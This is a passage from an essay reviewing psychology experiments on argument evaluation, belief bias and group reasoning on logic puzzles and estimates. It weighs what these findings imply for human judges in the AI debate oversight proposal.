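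| Logical reasoning | 60% | 72% |
| Place and time of a photograph | 60% | 65% |
| Updating a probability | 52% | 44% |

Raters did best on the visual puzzle, where a reader who is told the rule can see that it fits the pattern. They were at chance on updating a probability, and the novices did little better than chance on a second probability problem (55%), on predicting the next move in a game of checkers (52%) and on estimating the number of candies in a jar (51%). An explanation can hardly prove that an estimate of the candies is right. A probability problem has a calculable answer, but even people who teach logic failed to recognise the better explanations. Only 7% of the teams' answers to that problem were correct, and Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had too few good explanations to compare.

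The type of problem did not determine how well novices judged explanations either. They did very well on one exercise in criticising an argument, but on another of the same type they chose the more accurate explanation only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. That figure is uncertain because most teams had solved the second exercise, so few pairs differed in accuracy.

The problem most relevant to comparing evaluation with production asked for the source of a document. Only 17% of the teams' answers were correct, yet novices picked the more accurate of two explanations 74% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because choosing between two explanations is easier than finding an answer from nothing. But the novices did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. On the probability problem, where the teams did even worse, the novices' 52% was no better than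 guessing.

Raters may also have judged by features other than the reasoning. Marcoci and colleagues found that the accuracy of the answers had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' choices, 0.34 with the novices' choices and 0.27 with the length of the explanation, so the novices did only somewhat better than a rule of preferring the longer text. The raters also worked fast, with a median of about nine seconds per choice for novices, although they had often read the texts in an earlier pairing. More time might have improved their choices.

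A debate judge also has to keep track of which argument answers which. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, tested this skill on 130 young adults. In one example, Alice said she would be at the library today, but John says she fell ill this morning, and John is a notorious liar who makes up stories about her. The attack on John removes the reason to doubt that Alice is at the library. Participants drew the attacks between such arguments and decided which arguments to accept, and their judgments of what attacked what matched the predictions of a formal theory of argument. The paper also discusses earlier findings that confidence in a claim falls when someone attacks it and recovers when someone else defeats the attack. The judge in Irving and Askell's holiday example changes sides in the same way when Blue answers the passport objection. These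 exchanges are only a few sentences long, and the participants did not have to find out whether John was a liar.

### Trust in the source

People could be able to tell good arguments from bad ones and still lose that ability when they distrust the speaker. Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019) tested this in four experiments in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments*. A demonstrative argument, such as a mathematical proof, proves its conclusion to anyone who follows it. The researchers varied how much participants trusted the source of such an argument, and also looked at how confident participants were in the answer it challenged.

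Confidence made no difference. Trust sometimes did, but reaction times and the participants' performance on new problems of the same kind suggested that its effect was indirect. People seemed to consider an argument from an untrustworthy source fewer times, rather than judge it by a different standard. This agrees with Mercier and Sperber's view of how a speaker's status affects listeners.

The result may not hold for arguments that fall short of proof. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Force of the Argument Source*, found that a source's partiality influenced how people evaluated political arguments. This influence need not be a mistake. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that traditional theories of argument leave out the reliability of the source, and defend a Bayesian approach that treats an argument as evidence that should change a person's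 degree of belief. In that approach, a reliable source can make an argument stronger. For example, how much a witness's account proves depends on whether the witness saw the event and is honest.

If both debaters in an AI debate are copies of one system, a judge's distrust of that system cannot favor either side. It could still make the verdict worse if it leads the judge to read both sides carelessly.

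### Prior belief

The main evidence against premise 2 is that people's existing beliefs affect how they evaluate arguments. In the classic experiment, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing and thought its methods were better. After reading both studies, each group also reported that its original view had become stronger.

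Since then, psychologists have tried to compare the influence of belief with the influence of argument quality. In 1997, Keith Stanovich and Richard West had people rate one-sentence arguments whose strength eight philosophers had confirmed, and found that people's beliefs predicted the ratings better than the arguments' strength did. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, used longer arguments like those people see on social media. Their 152 American participants first rated how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, on a seven-point scale. They then rated the quality of one 75-word argument for or against each claim on a six-point scale.

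The arguments came in three types. Good ones gave strong evidence for their conclusion. Inconsistent ones gave evidence for the conclusion, then against it, then for it again. Authority-based ones relied on a politician, celebrity or organisation holding the view. On average, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above authority-based ones, so they could tell the types apart. But each step of belief towards a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by 0.30 points and lowered the rating of an argument against it by 0.35. From one end of the belief scale to the other, these effects average 1.95 points, about a third more than the largest difference between types of argument.

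The comparison of 1.95 with 1.45 depends partly on the materials, because worse arguments would have produced a larger effect of quality. It is more informative to estimate how a judge would choose between two sides. Belief and quality did not interact, so their effects can roughly be added. Someone at the very end of the belief scale would then rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. Someone two steps from the middle would prefer the good argument to the appeal to authority, but not to an inconsistent argument for their own side. Only people close to the middle would choose the good argument every time. Deans-Browne and colleagues did not ask anyone to make this choice, so these estimates are extrapolated from separate ratings.

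In signal detection terms, these people could still discriminate between good and bad arguments. Even strong partisans rated good arguments above bad ones by the usual margin, as long as both supported the same conclusion. Their beliefs made them lenient towards one side and strict towards the other. Psychologists who study syllogisms have long debated whether a believable conclusion makes people worse at logic or only more willing to say "valid". Even the second effect would be a problem for a debate judge. Suppose prior belief adds one standard deviation to the impression that the favoured side makes on the illustrative judge with a d′ of 1.03. That judge will be right about 92% of the time when the favoured side is right, and about 51% of the time when it is wrong.

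Irving and Askell hoped that judges could check whether a debater's arguments are consistent with one another, but these readers marked down a text that argued against itself less than one that cited the president. Deans-Browne and colleagues suspect that people overlook a contradiction when strong evidence surrounds it. The inconsistency in this text was mild, since the opposing statement could be true alongside the others. In a debate, an opponent would also have every reason to point it out.

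A year later, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues repeated the finding with 112 people in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025). Good arguments scored 0.68 points above inconsistent ones, and belief made a difference of 1.2 points from one end of the belief scale to the other. The researchers suspected that an argument people agree with brings related knowledge to mind, which they then mistake for part of the argument. If so, people should falsely remember more supporting statements from arguments they agree with than from those they disagree with. A surprise memory test did not consistently show this, so it is still unclear why belief has this effect.

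### Mercier's reply

The theory already accounts for part of this bias. Selective laziness predicts that people will accept weak arguments for their own side too easily. Mercier and Sperber also argued in 2011 that people with an opinion to defend respond to a challenging argument by looking for counterarguments. On that reading, biased ratings come largely from myside bias in producing counterarguments, and people evaluate well when they care more about finding the right answer than defending an old one. A paid judge with no stake in the question should come closer to this condition than a voter rating arguments about abortion.

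Mercier's more direct reply draws on the four experiments on demonstrative arguments, in which people who were sure of their answer evaluated a proof against it no differently from people who were unsure. If belief always distorted evaluation, the two groups should have differed. Trouche, Shao and Mercier argue that people might also evaluate non-demonstrative arguments objectively, but the evidence on political arguments does not easily fit this hypothesis.

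The two research programmes disagree most clearly about people who dislike a conclusion. Trouche and colleagues expect such people to be stricter and better at telling good arguments from bad, as Jonathan Evans and his co-authors found with syllogisms in 1983. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that they were stricter but no better at telling the two apart, because the gap between good and bad arguments was about the same whether or not people agreed with the conclusion. In the earlier *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann found no interaction between belief and argument quality when they treated the ratings as a continuous scale. When they sorted the same ratings into two categories and applied signal detection, discrimination improved as people's beliefs grew stronger, which they had not expected. They concluded that the best way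 to measure the bias is an open question.

Another defence is that using prior beliefs to judge an argument can be reasonable. On the Bayesian account that the 2025 paper cites, someone with good grounds for a belief should find an argument against it less convincing than a newcomer would. This defence works better for the people in these experiments than for the debate judge. Relying on prior belief improves verdicts when the belief is right more often than not, but on the unfamiliar questions that AI debate is meant for, the wrong answer will sometimes seem more plausible to an outsider.

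## Reasoning problems that groups solve and individuals fail

Premise 3 is that discussion leads people to correct answers because they evaluate one another's arguments well. Logic puzzles are the best test of this, since people tend to fail them alone and solve them in groups. The puzzles also have undisputed right answers, so researchers can record who had the answer before the discussion and who accepted it afterwards.

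### The four cards

Peter Wason's 1966 selection task uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must name the cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule holds for all four: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7. Nearly everyone sees that an odd number on the back of the A would break the rule. The K is irrelevant because the rule is only about vowels. Turning over the 4 cannot expose a violation, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its back. Few people working alone realize that a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule.

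Someone who understands the answer can explain it in two sentences. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, and only the A and the 7 could be such a card. The listeners can then check this against the four cards themselves.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates in 1998. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose correctly. The other 111 worked in 20 groups of five or six. Ten groups discussed the task from the beginning, and 70% of these groups solved it. In the other ten, members answered alone before discussing the task, and 80% of these groups solved it.

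Later experiments found the same pattern with smaller gains. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), 9% of individuals' answers were correct, compared with 50% of groups' answers. In an experiment that Mercier and his co-authors published in 2016, the figures were 20% and 63%, according to *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024).

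*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies in which people solved the selection task and estimated how often individuals and groups would get it right. The samples came from the United States, India and Japan, and included European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated the gain from group discussion, even after the researchers had explained the answer or people had worked on the task in groups. So a hunch that ordinary people could not follow an argument for the correct answer is weak evidence against human judges, at least for puzzles of this kind.

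### What "truth wins" predicts

Truth wins is the pattern in which a group gives the right answer whenever at least one member has it. It provides a benchmark for how well groups should do. Suppose that each person has a probability *p* of solving the problem alone, and that people form groups of *n* at random. The probability that nobody in a group has the answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected share of correct groups is

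1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.09, this gives 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. If a correct member needs at least one ally to convince the rest, one also has to subtract the groups with exactly one correct member:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

For groups of five, this gives only 7%.

Moshman and Geil's groups did far better than either figure. Their 111 students must have formed nine groups of five and eleven of six. Truth wins predicts that about eight of those 20 groups would be correct, but 15 were. If the prediction were right, a result at least this good would occur by chance about twice in a thousand attempts.

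Some groups therefore seem to have worked out an answer that no member started with. Moshman and Geil likewise reported that the groups typically put together a more sophisticated set of arguments than most individuals produced, and they attributed the groups' success to reasoning together rather than to imitation or peer pressure.

The arithmetic is weaker than it looks, though, because the 9% rate comes from only three of 32 people. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 25%, and "truth wins" alone would explain the result if the rate were about 22%. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives the individual rate in this experiment as 10% to 20%. At 20%, "truth wins" predicts success rates of 67% for groups of five and 74% for groups of six, which is about what Moshman and Geil observed.

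Experiments that record every member's answer before the discussion give better evidence. Trouche and colleagues ran two, one with university students and one with ten-year-olds. In 48 of the discussions, no member had the right answer beforehand, and 12 of those discussions still reached it. The rate varied widely by problem, from one in 17 to six in 14. If Moshman and Geil's groups also reached the right answer a quarter of the time when no member had it at the start, the expected share of correct groups would rise from 41% to about 55%, still short of the actual 75%.

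The selection task suits this kind of cooperation because its answer combines two insights, that the 4 card doesn't matter and that the 7 card does. One group member may see the first and another the second. Mercier writes that when students work together, argument mostly spreads and combines their insights and less often generates entirely new solutions.

One of the debaters in an AI debate should supply the answer, so the judge doesn't have to come up with it. The more important group result for AI debate is therefore how reliably people who lack the right answer accept it from someone who has it.

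### Arguments or confidence

People might accept the right answer because they follow the argument, or because the person giving it sounds sure. Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that on perceptual and general-knowledge questions, one can reproduce the outcome of a group discussion by adding up the members' individual judgments and giving more weight to the confident ones. If logic puzzles worked the same way, groups would succeed only because people who are right tend to be confident, and their success would be weak evidence of how well people evaluate arguments.

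Some results with mathematical problems suggest that members' confidence affects a group's answer. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right gave the right answer. In 12 other pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs gave that member's wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves if they were unsure of it.

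Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations, first by removing every sign of confidence from the argument. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. After answering each problem, the student read a printed explanation taken from an earlier participant. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. They never did so in the 35 cases where they had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer.

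The second experiment, with 215 people online, also measured confidence. In its puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants had to decide whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that one cannot tell, because Linda may or may not be married.

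Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of those 65 could then justify it correctly. Confidence did not seem to make people harder to persuade. Among the more confident half, 42% changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether people followed the logic of an argument or only reacted to how it sounded. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the argument for "yes", which was now unsound.

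One of the control experiments resembles a very short debate, in which everyone read an argument for each side. Of the 55 people in the analysis, all five who had been right kept their answer, and 21 of the 50 who had been wrong switched to the right one. This raised the share with the right answer from 9% to 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random. These readers had already committed to an answer, which a debate judge need not have done, and nobody rebutted the wrong argument. Even so, more than half of the people who held a common misconception remained unconvinced by a short and complete proof.

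In the third experiment, Swiss university students answered the Linda puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five until they agreed. After excluding a few groups, including one that objected that widowers and people in civil unions might not count as either married or unmarried, the researchers had 87 students in 22 groups. Working alone, 22% were right, and after discussion 63% were. Eleven groups had at least one member who had been right alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, one student convinced the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had been wrong at first.

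Trouche and colleagues suggest that a conversation is more convincing than a printed argument because people can rephrase their arguments and answer objections. An AI debate with several rounds allows some of this. A group member who doesn't understand can say so, but if a debate's judge is silent, the debater who is right may never find out what the judge has misunderstood. This happened in one of the trials that Irving and Askell describe.

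The fourth experiment, with 151 French ten-year-olds, shows that confidence can still matter. The children solved three arithmetic problems alone and discussed two of them in groups of four or five. On two of the problems, groups with a correct member adopted the right answer in 14 of 15 discussions. The most confident child was wrong in 12 of these 15, and the group still adopted the right answer in 11 of those 12. On the third problem, groups with a correct member adopted the right answer in only eight of 13 discussions.

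That problem, about a stamp collector, adapts an old puzzle about a horse trader who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $20, the difference between what he receives and what he pays in total, but the wrong answers are tempting. A quarter of the children solved their version alone, more than solved either of the other two problems, and they had sound reasons for their answers. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children found it difficult to contradict a confident classmate. Johnson and Torcivia had found the same pattern in pairs of adults in 1967.

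The researchers deliberately chose problems on which arguments should matter most. They explain that if confidence had dominated even there, it would probably dominate elsewhere, but that the opposite result doesn't imply that arguments dominate elsewhere. The experiments show that people can judge an argument by its content and ignore how sure anyone is, but not how often they do so on other questions.

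The choice of problems may also explain why these participants changed their minds so readily, although people in other experiments rate arguments largely by whether they already believe the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think, but had not tested, that the argument about Linda may be simple enough to produce insight before the reader starts looking for counterarguments. If they are right, people would be less open to a longer argument that gives them time to object.

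### How a right answer spreads

People who accept an answer because they have understood the argument should be able to convince others with it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 first-year students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students worked on the bat and ball problem and the Linda puzzle, first alone and then with the students sitting around them. Half of the groups were allowed to talk, while the others could only look at their neighbours' answers.

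Right answers spread quickly through the groups that talked, even in one group where only two of 14 students had started with the right answer and another where only three of 24 had. Most of the students who were wrong had been very confident. Students who saw their neighbours' answers without hearing their reasons improved no faster than students who worked alone. One of the groups that talked began its discussion with no correct member and never found the answer.

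The researchers then passed arguments down chains of people online. Each participant answered the Linda puzzle, read an argument for the right answer written by someone in the previous round, and then wrote an argument for their own final answer. After eight rounds, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. People often changed the wording, and some wrote a fuller explanation than the one they had read, so they had not memorised the arguments.

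In a related experiment, people read an incomplete argument, for instance only the claim that Linda's marital status makes no difference. It convinced 26 people, and 18 of them then wrote out the complete argument. The hint contained nothing people could not have thought of themselves, but some people needed it to find the complete argument.

In the chains, the researchers passed on only complete arguments by people who had started with the wrong answer. The result therefore shows that people who have understood such an argument can explain it to others, but not that good explanations would replace bad ones if people passed on whatever they liked.

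Claidière and colleagues also studied conformity and authority. When they told people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer, nobody who had been wrong changed their mind. When people also read an argument for each answer, 62% of those who had been wrong switched if told that the majority favoured the right answer, and 47% if told that it favoured the wrong one. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

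The researchers' authority had more effect. When they told people the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when the researchers also gave the argument. But only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could give a complete and correct reason for it. A judge who sides with the debater who seems more expert relies on the same kind of trust, which offers no protection when the expert is wrong.

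### Whether people keep the group's answer

A group member can also go along with the others without being convinced. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, asked people for their own answers before and after a discussion. Participants learned that emissions add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, that oceans and plants absorb some of it, and that emissions had grown to twice the rate of absorption. They then chose which of four graphs of future emissions would make the atmospheric concentration level off by 2100.

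People often mistakenly choose a graph on which emissions level off. The concentration would then keep rising, just as the water in a bath rises while more runs in than drains out. To stop the rise, emissions have to fall until they equal absorption.

The 141 participants from the University of Western Australia first answered alone. Then 21 spent ten minutes reconsidering by themselves, 40 discussed the question in pairs through an online chat, and 80 chatted in groups of four. Those who reconsidered alone were right 38% of the time both before and after, and four in five typed nothing in the space for their reflections. This fits the selective laziness that Trouche's later experiments found.

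Pairs gave the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the same people alone. When the researchers later asked each person which graph they would have chosen themselves, they were again right 52.5% of the time. With only 20 pairs, the joint gain was too small to rule out chance. Members of the groups of four were right 41.3% of the time alone, 75% together and 61.3% alone afterwards, so they kept about three fifths of the gain.

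A judge decides an AI debate only once, so it would do no harm if the judge later forgot why one side was right. But the judge has no group to go along with, so the individual answers after the discussion (52.5% and 61.3%) are a better guide to how many people the arguments convinced than the joint answers (65% and 75%). The individual figures are also less impressive.

In this study, people answered the same question again a few minutes later. Trouche and colleagues used a harder test, in which the Swiss students solved two new puzzles after discussing the Linda puzzle. The right answer was "yes" to one and "cannot be determined" to the other, so nobody could solve both by repeating the group's answer. Both were solved by 39% of the students, compared with the 22% who had solved the original puzzle alone. Of the 55 students whose group had found the right answer, 31 solved both. The ten-year-olds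 who had met the right answer in a group did about as well on new problems as those who had heard it explained by the experimenter. Discussion can therefore teach people something lasting, although many who accept an answer do not understand it well enough to apply it to new problems.

Xie and colleagues describe the climate task as a truth-wins problem, but their counts show exceptions. In each condition, 15 of the 20 pairs or groups had at least one member who had chosen the right graph while working alone. Only 13 pairs gave the right answer together. Fifteen groups of four did, but two of those had started without a correct member, so two groups that had one must have answered wrongly. One reason may be that the question was multiple choice. About one in nine of the people who chose the right graph did not give the right explanation, so they had no good argument to offer the others.

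The truth-wins formula makes all these problems comparable. The table's predictions for the Linda puzzle and the children's problems assume groups of four, which is close to the average group size.

| Problem | Right alone | Predicted for groups | Groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task (Moshman and Geil) | 9% | 41% | 75% |
| Linda puzzle | 22% | 63% | 64% |
| Children's problem about machines | 7% | 25% | 30% |
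| Children's textbook problem | 13% | 43% | 61% |
| Stamp-collector problem | 25% | 68% | 58% |
| Climate graphs, pairs | 52.5% | 77% | 65% |
| Climate graphs, groups of four | 41% | 88% | 75% |

The groups did worse than predicted on the three problems at the bottom, which are also the ones that individuals solved most often. The numbers are small and the comparison is rough, but they suggest that an answer can be hard to find and easy to demonstrate, or the reverse. Only 7% of the children solved the machines problem on their own, yet all six groups that included one of them adopted the answer. Many more solved the stamp-collector problem, but they often failed to convince the others. Whether a judge would accept an answer from a debater depends on how easy it is to demonstrate and has little to do with how hard it is to find.

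### What these problems have in common

Each of these problems contains all the information needed to solve it. Once someone explains the right answer, listeners can check it using only arithmetic or logic they already understand. Psychologists say such answers have high demonstrability, meaning that someone who has the right answer can show the others that it is right.

Premise 3 is well supported for these puzzles. People accepted right answers from outnumbered and hesitant speakers and usually rejected wrong ones, and on most of the puzzles confidence or conformity explained little of this pattern. But evaluating an argument here meant following two or three steps, each obvious once stated. People who do that well might still be bad at weighing many pieces of evidence that each prove only a little. We cannot tell from these puzzles whether groups succeed through a general skill in weighing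 arguments or because the answers are easy to check.

Mercier writes that a dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives, for example if everyone gains from having more accurate beliefs. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced face-to-face discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, in which people had conflicting incentives, and found that participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups. This is encouraging for AI debate, which sets two debaters against each other. However, the result may be due to the task, since a person can confirm its answer without considering anyone's motives.

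Even in logic, groups don't do better than individuals on every kind of problem. Massolo and colleagues gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentinian undergraduates, half of whom worked alone and half in groups of three to five, and asked whether each conclusion followed. Groups recognised 81% of the valid syllogisms, and individuals recognised 68%. Groups did no better on the invalid ones, judging 70% correctly compared with 74% for individuals. They did worst on invalid syllogisms with a believable conclusion, judging about half correctly compared with 61% for individuals. A second study with 115 students also found no gain on invalid syllogisms.

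Ordinary discussion did not help groups with some reasoning problems. One starts from two statements, that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concludes that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, since both statements could hold in a world where every writer was a famous woman who did not act. To see the flaw, someone has to imagine that world, and nobody has a reason to try when the conclusion is true. If no group member does, discussion cannot correct the mistake. In an AI debate, the opposing debater has a reason to look for the counterexample and present it, so debate might help on these problems. That would depend on the opponent finding the flaw and on the judge accepting it even though the conclusion sounds right.

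Groups also do less well when people have to work out a general rule from examples. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups found correct rules only as often as the second-best of the four individuals, as one would expect if a member with the right idea needed an ally. They were as good as the best individual at avoiding implausible rules. Examples can refute a proposed rule but never fully prove one, so a member who has found the right rule cannot demonstrate it the way someone can demonstrate the answer to the four-card problem.

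## Questions on which discussion does not find the answer

The puzzles that groups solve most reliably have answers that one member can prove to the others. In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that make such a demonstration possible:

1. The group shares a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic, in which the question has a right answer.
2. The group has enough information to work out that answer.
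3. Members who do not have the answer can recognise it when someone proposes it.
4. A member who has the answer is able and willing to show it to the others, and has time to do so.

The four-card puzzle meets all four conditions. A group asked how many lifts the Empire State Building has fails the second condition, unless someone knows the answer. A group of laypeople with one mathematician may fail the third, because the others may not be able to follow the mathematician's proof, even if it is flawless.

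*The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* (Richardson and Keil, 2022) describes a scale of demonstrability that runs from mathematics down to attitudes and preferences. Many questions lie in between. For example, a group that knows how far New York is from Chicago can reject some guesses about the distance from New York to Cleveland as too high or too low, but cannot work out the exact distance from that alone.

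Laughlin called the tasks at the top of the scale intellective and those at the bottom judgmental. According to Massolo and colleagues, an intellective task has a demonstrably correct answer within a mathematical, logical, scientific or verbal system, while a judgmental task calls for an evaluative, behavioural or aesthetic judgment and has no demonstrably right answer. Deciding how much money someone should receive for losing a little finger at work is a judgmental task. A group member who thinks the others have the wrong figure can give reasons, but cannot show that rejecting those reasons would be a mistake. The number of people on each side is then one of the few things everyone can see, and the majority tends to decide.

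When few people would find the right answer alone, a group does much better if one correct member can convince the others than if the majority decides. If one person in five would answer correctly alone, a group of five gets the answer 67% of the time when one correct member is enough. When the majority decides, the group needs at least three members who were right from the start, and it succeeds only 6% of the time.

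People seem to learn early in life that discussion helps more with some questions than with others. Richardson and Keil asked 40 adults and 80 children whether it would be more helpful to hear one answer from five people who had talked together, or separate answers from five people who had not. On a scale from 1 (definitely separate answers) to 4 (definitely a discussion), adults averaged 3.45 for puzzles such as a small sudoku and 1.83 for questions such as which fruit is most popular in the world. Nine- and ten-year-olds gave similar ratings. Seven- and eight-year-olds also preferred discussion for the puzzles but had no clear preference for the popularity questions.

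A group can also reach better answers by talking without anyone evaluating an argument. Its members may pool facts. For example, if one person knows that an animal swims and another knows that it flies, together they can guess that it is a duck. Their errors may also cancel out, as when one person's estimate is too high and another's is too low. Only improvements that come from telling good arguments from bad ones support the claim that discussion works because people evaluate arguments well, and so give a reason to trust the judge in an AI debate. The judge does learn facts from the debaters, but has to decide which debater to believe.

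### Syllogisms with believable conclusions

Logic is an intellective subject, yet in the study by Massolo and colleagues, discussion helped students only with valid syllogisms. The table compares their results with voting. If three people each have a probability *p* of being right and vote without talking, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The first and last columns follow from the study's average scores, and the middle column applies the formula to the first.

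| Syllogism | Individuals right | Three people voting | Discussion groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 84% | 93% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 53% | 54% | 69% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 88% | 96% | 91% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 61% | 66% | 50% |

Groups did much better than a vote would have on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, such as one concluding that some wolves fly. The gain probably came from evaluating arguments, since a member who saw that the conclusion followed could take the others through the steps. On valid syllogisms with believable conclusions, voting alone could account for the whole improvement.

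On invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, groups did worse than a vote. They also fell far short of the 94% accuracy that truth wins predicts for groups of three, so many students who had the right answer must have failed to convince their group. Massolo and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the selective processing model, a theory of how belief affects logical reasoning. On this theory, people who find a conclusion believable try to imagine one situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, and accept the conclusion if they succeed. Such a situation exists for these syllogisms, and a group is more likely to find it than one person. The theory could also explain why a dissenter without a counterexample would struggle to convince the others.

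A signal detection analysis gives a similar result. When the conclusion was believable, groups accepted more of the valid syllogisms than individuals did (95% against 84%), but also more of the invalid ones (50% against 39%). Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was about 1.6, compared with 1.3 for individuals. When the conclusion was unbelievable, d′ was about 1.8 for groups and 1.2 for individuals. Discussion therefore improved discrimination most when the students had a reason to be suspicious, while much of its effect on believable conclusions was to make them accept more syllogisms, valid or not.

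These figures are approximate because the voting calculation treats the two syllogisms of each type as equally hard. The paper's significance tests counted all 120 people in the group condition separately, although groups of three to five would have given only 24 to 40 joint answers. The fall from 61% to 50% is therefore less certain than it appears in the paper. In the second study, groups again did slightly worse than individuals on these syllogisms, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

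### Estimating a number

Numerical estimates are less demonstrable than syllogisms, because a group without reference books can rarely prove the right number. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested logic problems and estimates on 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French cities, who sat in 33 groups of about 20 to more than 200 people. They thought about one problem in silence for five minutes and then discussed it with their neighbors, writing down their current answer every minute.

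On the logic problems, discussion worked as it had in small groups. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Linda puzzle and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat and ball problem. Estimates improved less. Visitors' average error fell from 96 to 52 for the number of goals scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145), and from 55 to 48 for the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73).

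To see where these gains came from, we have to separate the average error of the individuals from the error of their average. Suppose two people guess 95 and 195 goals. Each is wrong by 50, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and revise their guesses to 125 and 165, each is now wrong by only 20, but their average has not changed. In the World Cup groups, extreme guesses likewise moved inwards, while the average answer got closer to the truth in two groups and further from it in the other two. Discussion corrected an error made by the group as a whole only on the question about lifts, where nearly everyone had started too low and the average improved in all six groups.

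Mercier and Claidière argue that people were following arguments rather than drifting towards the group's average. During the discussion, the visitors moved towards the correct answer by about 36 goals and 7 lifts on average, but towards the group's original average by only 0.1 goals and 1.3 lifts. This is good evidence that they weren't just imitating the average, but it doesn't show whether they were evaluating arguments or pooling facts, since nobody recorded the conversations. If someone remembered that the World Cup has 64 matches and that a match usually has two or three goals, the others in the group would only have needed to believe those two facts and multiply to get close to 145.

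*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment, in which 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, then spent one minute per question in groups of five agreeing on an answer to four of the questions, then answered all eight alone again. After discussion, people's individual error was 31% lower. On the questions that groups had not discussed, averages of the second answers were less than 3% more accurate than averages of the first, so the improvement did not come from having a second chance to think.

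The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. But one group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses, and the average of two group answers was no more accurate than the average of ten first guesses. Discussion made the group answers less biased but also pushed them further apart, so the benefit appeared only after the researchers averaged several groups. Part of the improvement therefore comes from averaging errors, which doesn't help a judge who hears one debate and gives one verdict.

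The reduction in bias is still unexplained. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the group answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or adopting the most confident member's guess. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a second experiment, they asked 100 students how their groups had reached agreement. Sharing arguments and reasoning together received the highest average rating, 7.7 out of 10, while following whoever sounded most confident received between 6.0 and 6.9 depending on the question. The students may well have reasoned together, but ratings given afterwards are weak evidence of what changed anyone's mind in a one-minute conversation. For a question such as the height of a tower, sharing arguments would also mostly mean sharing facts.

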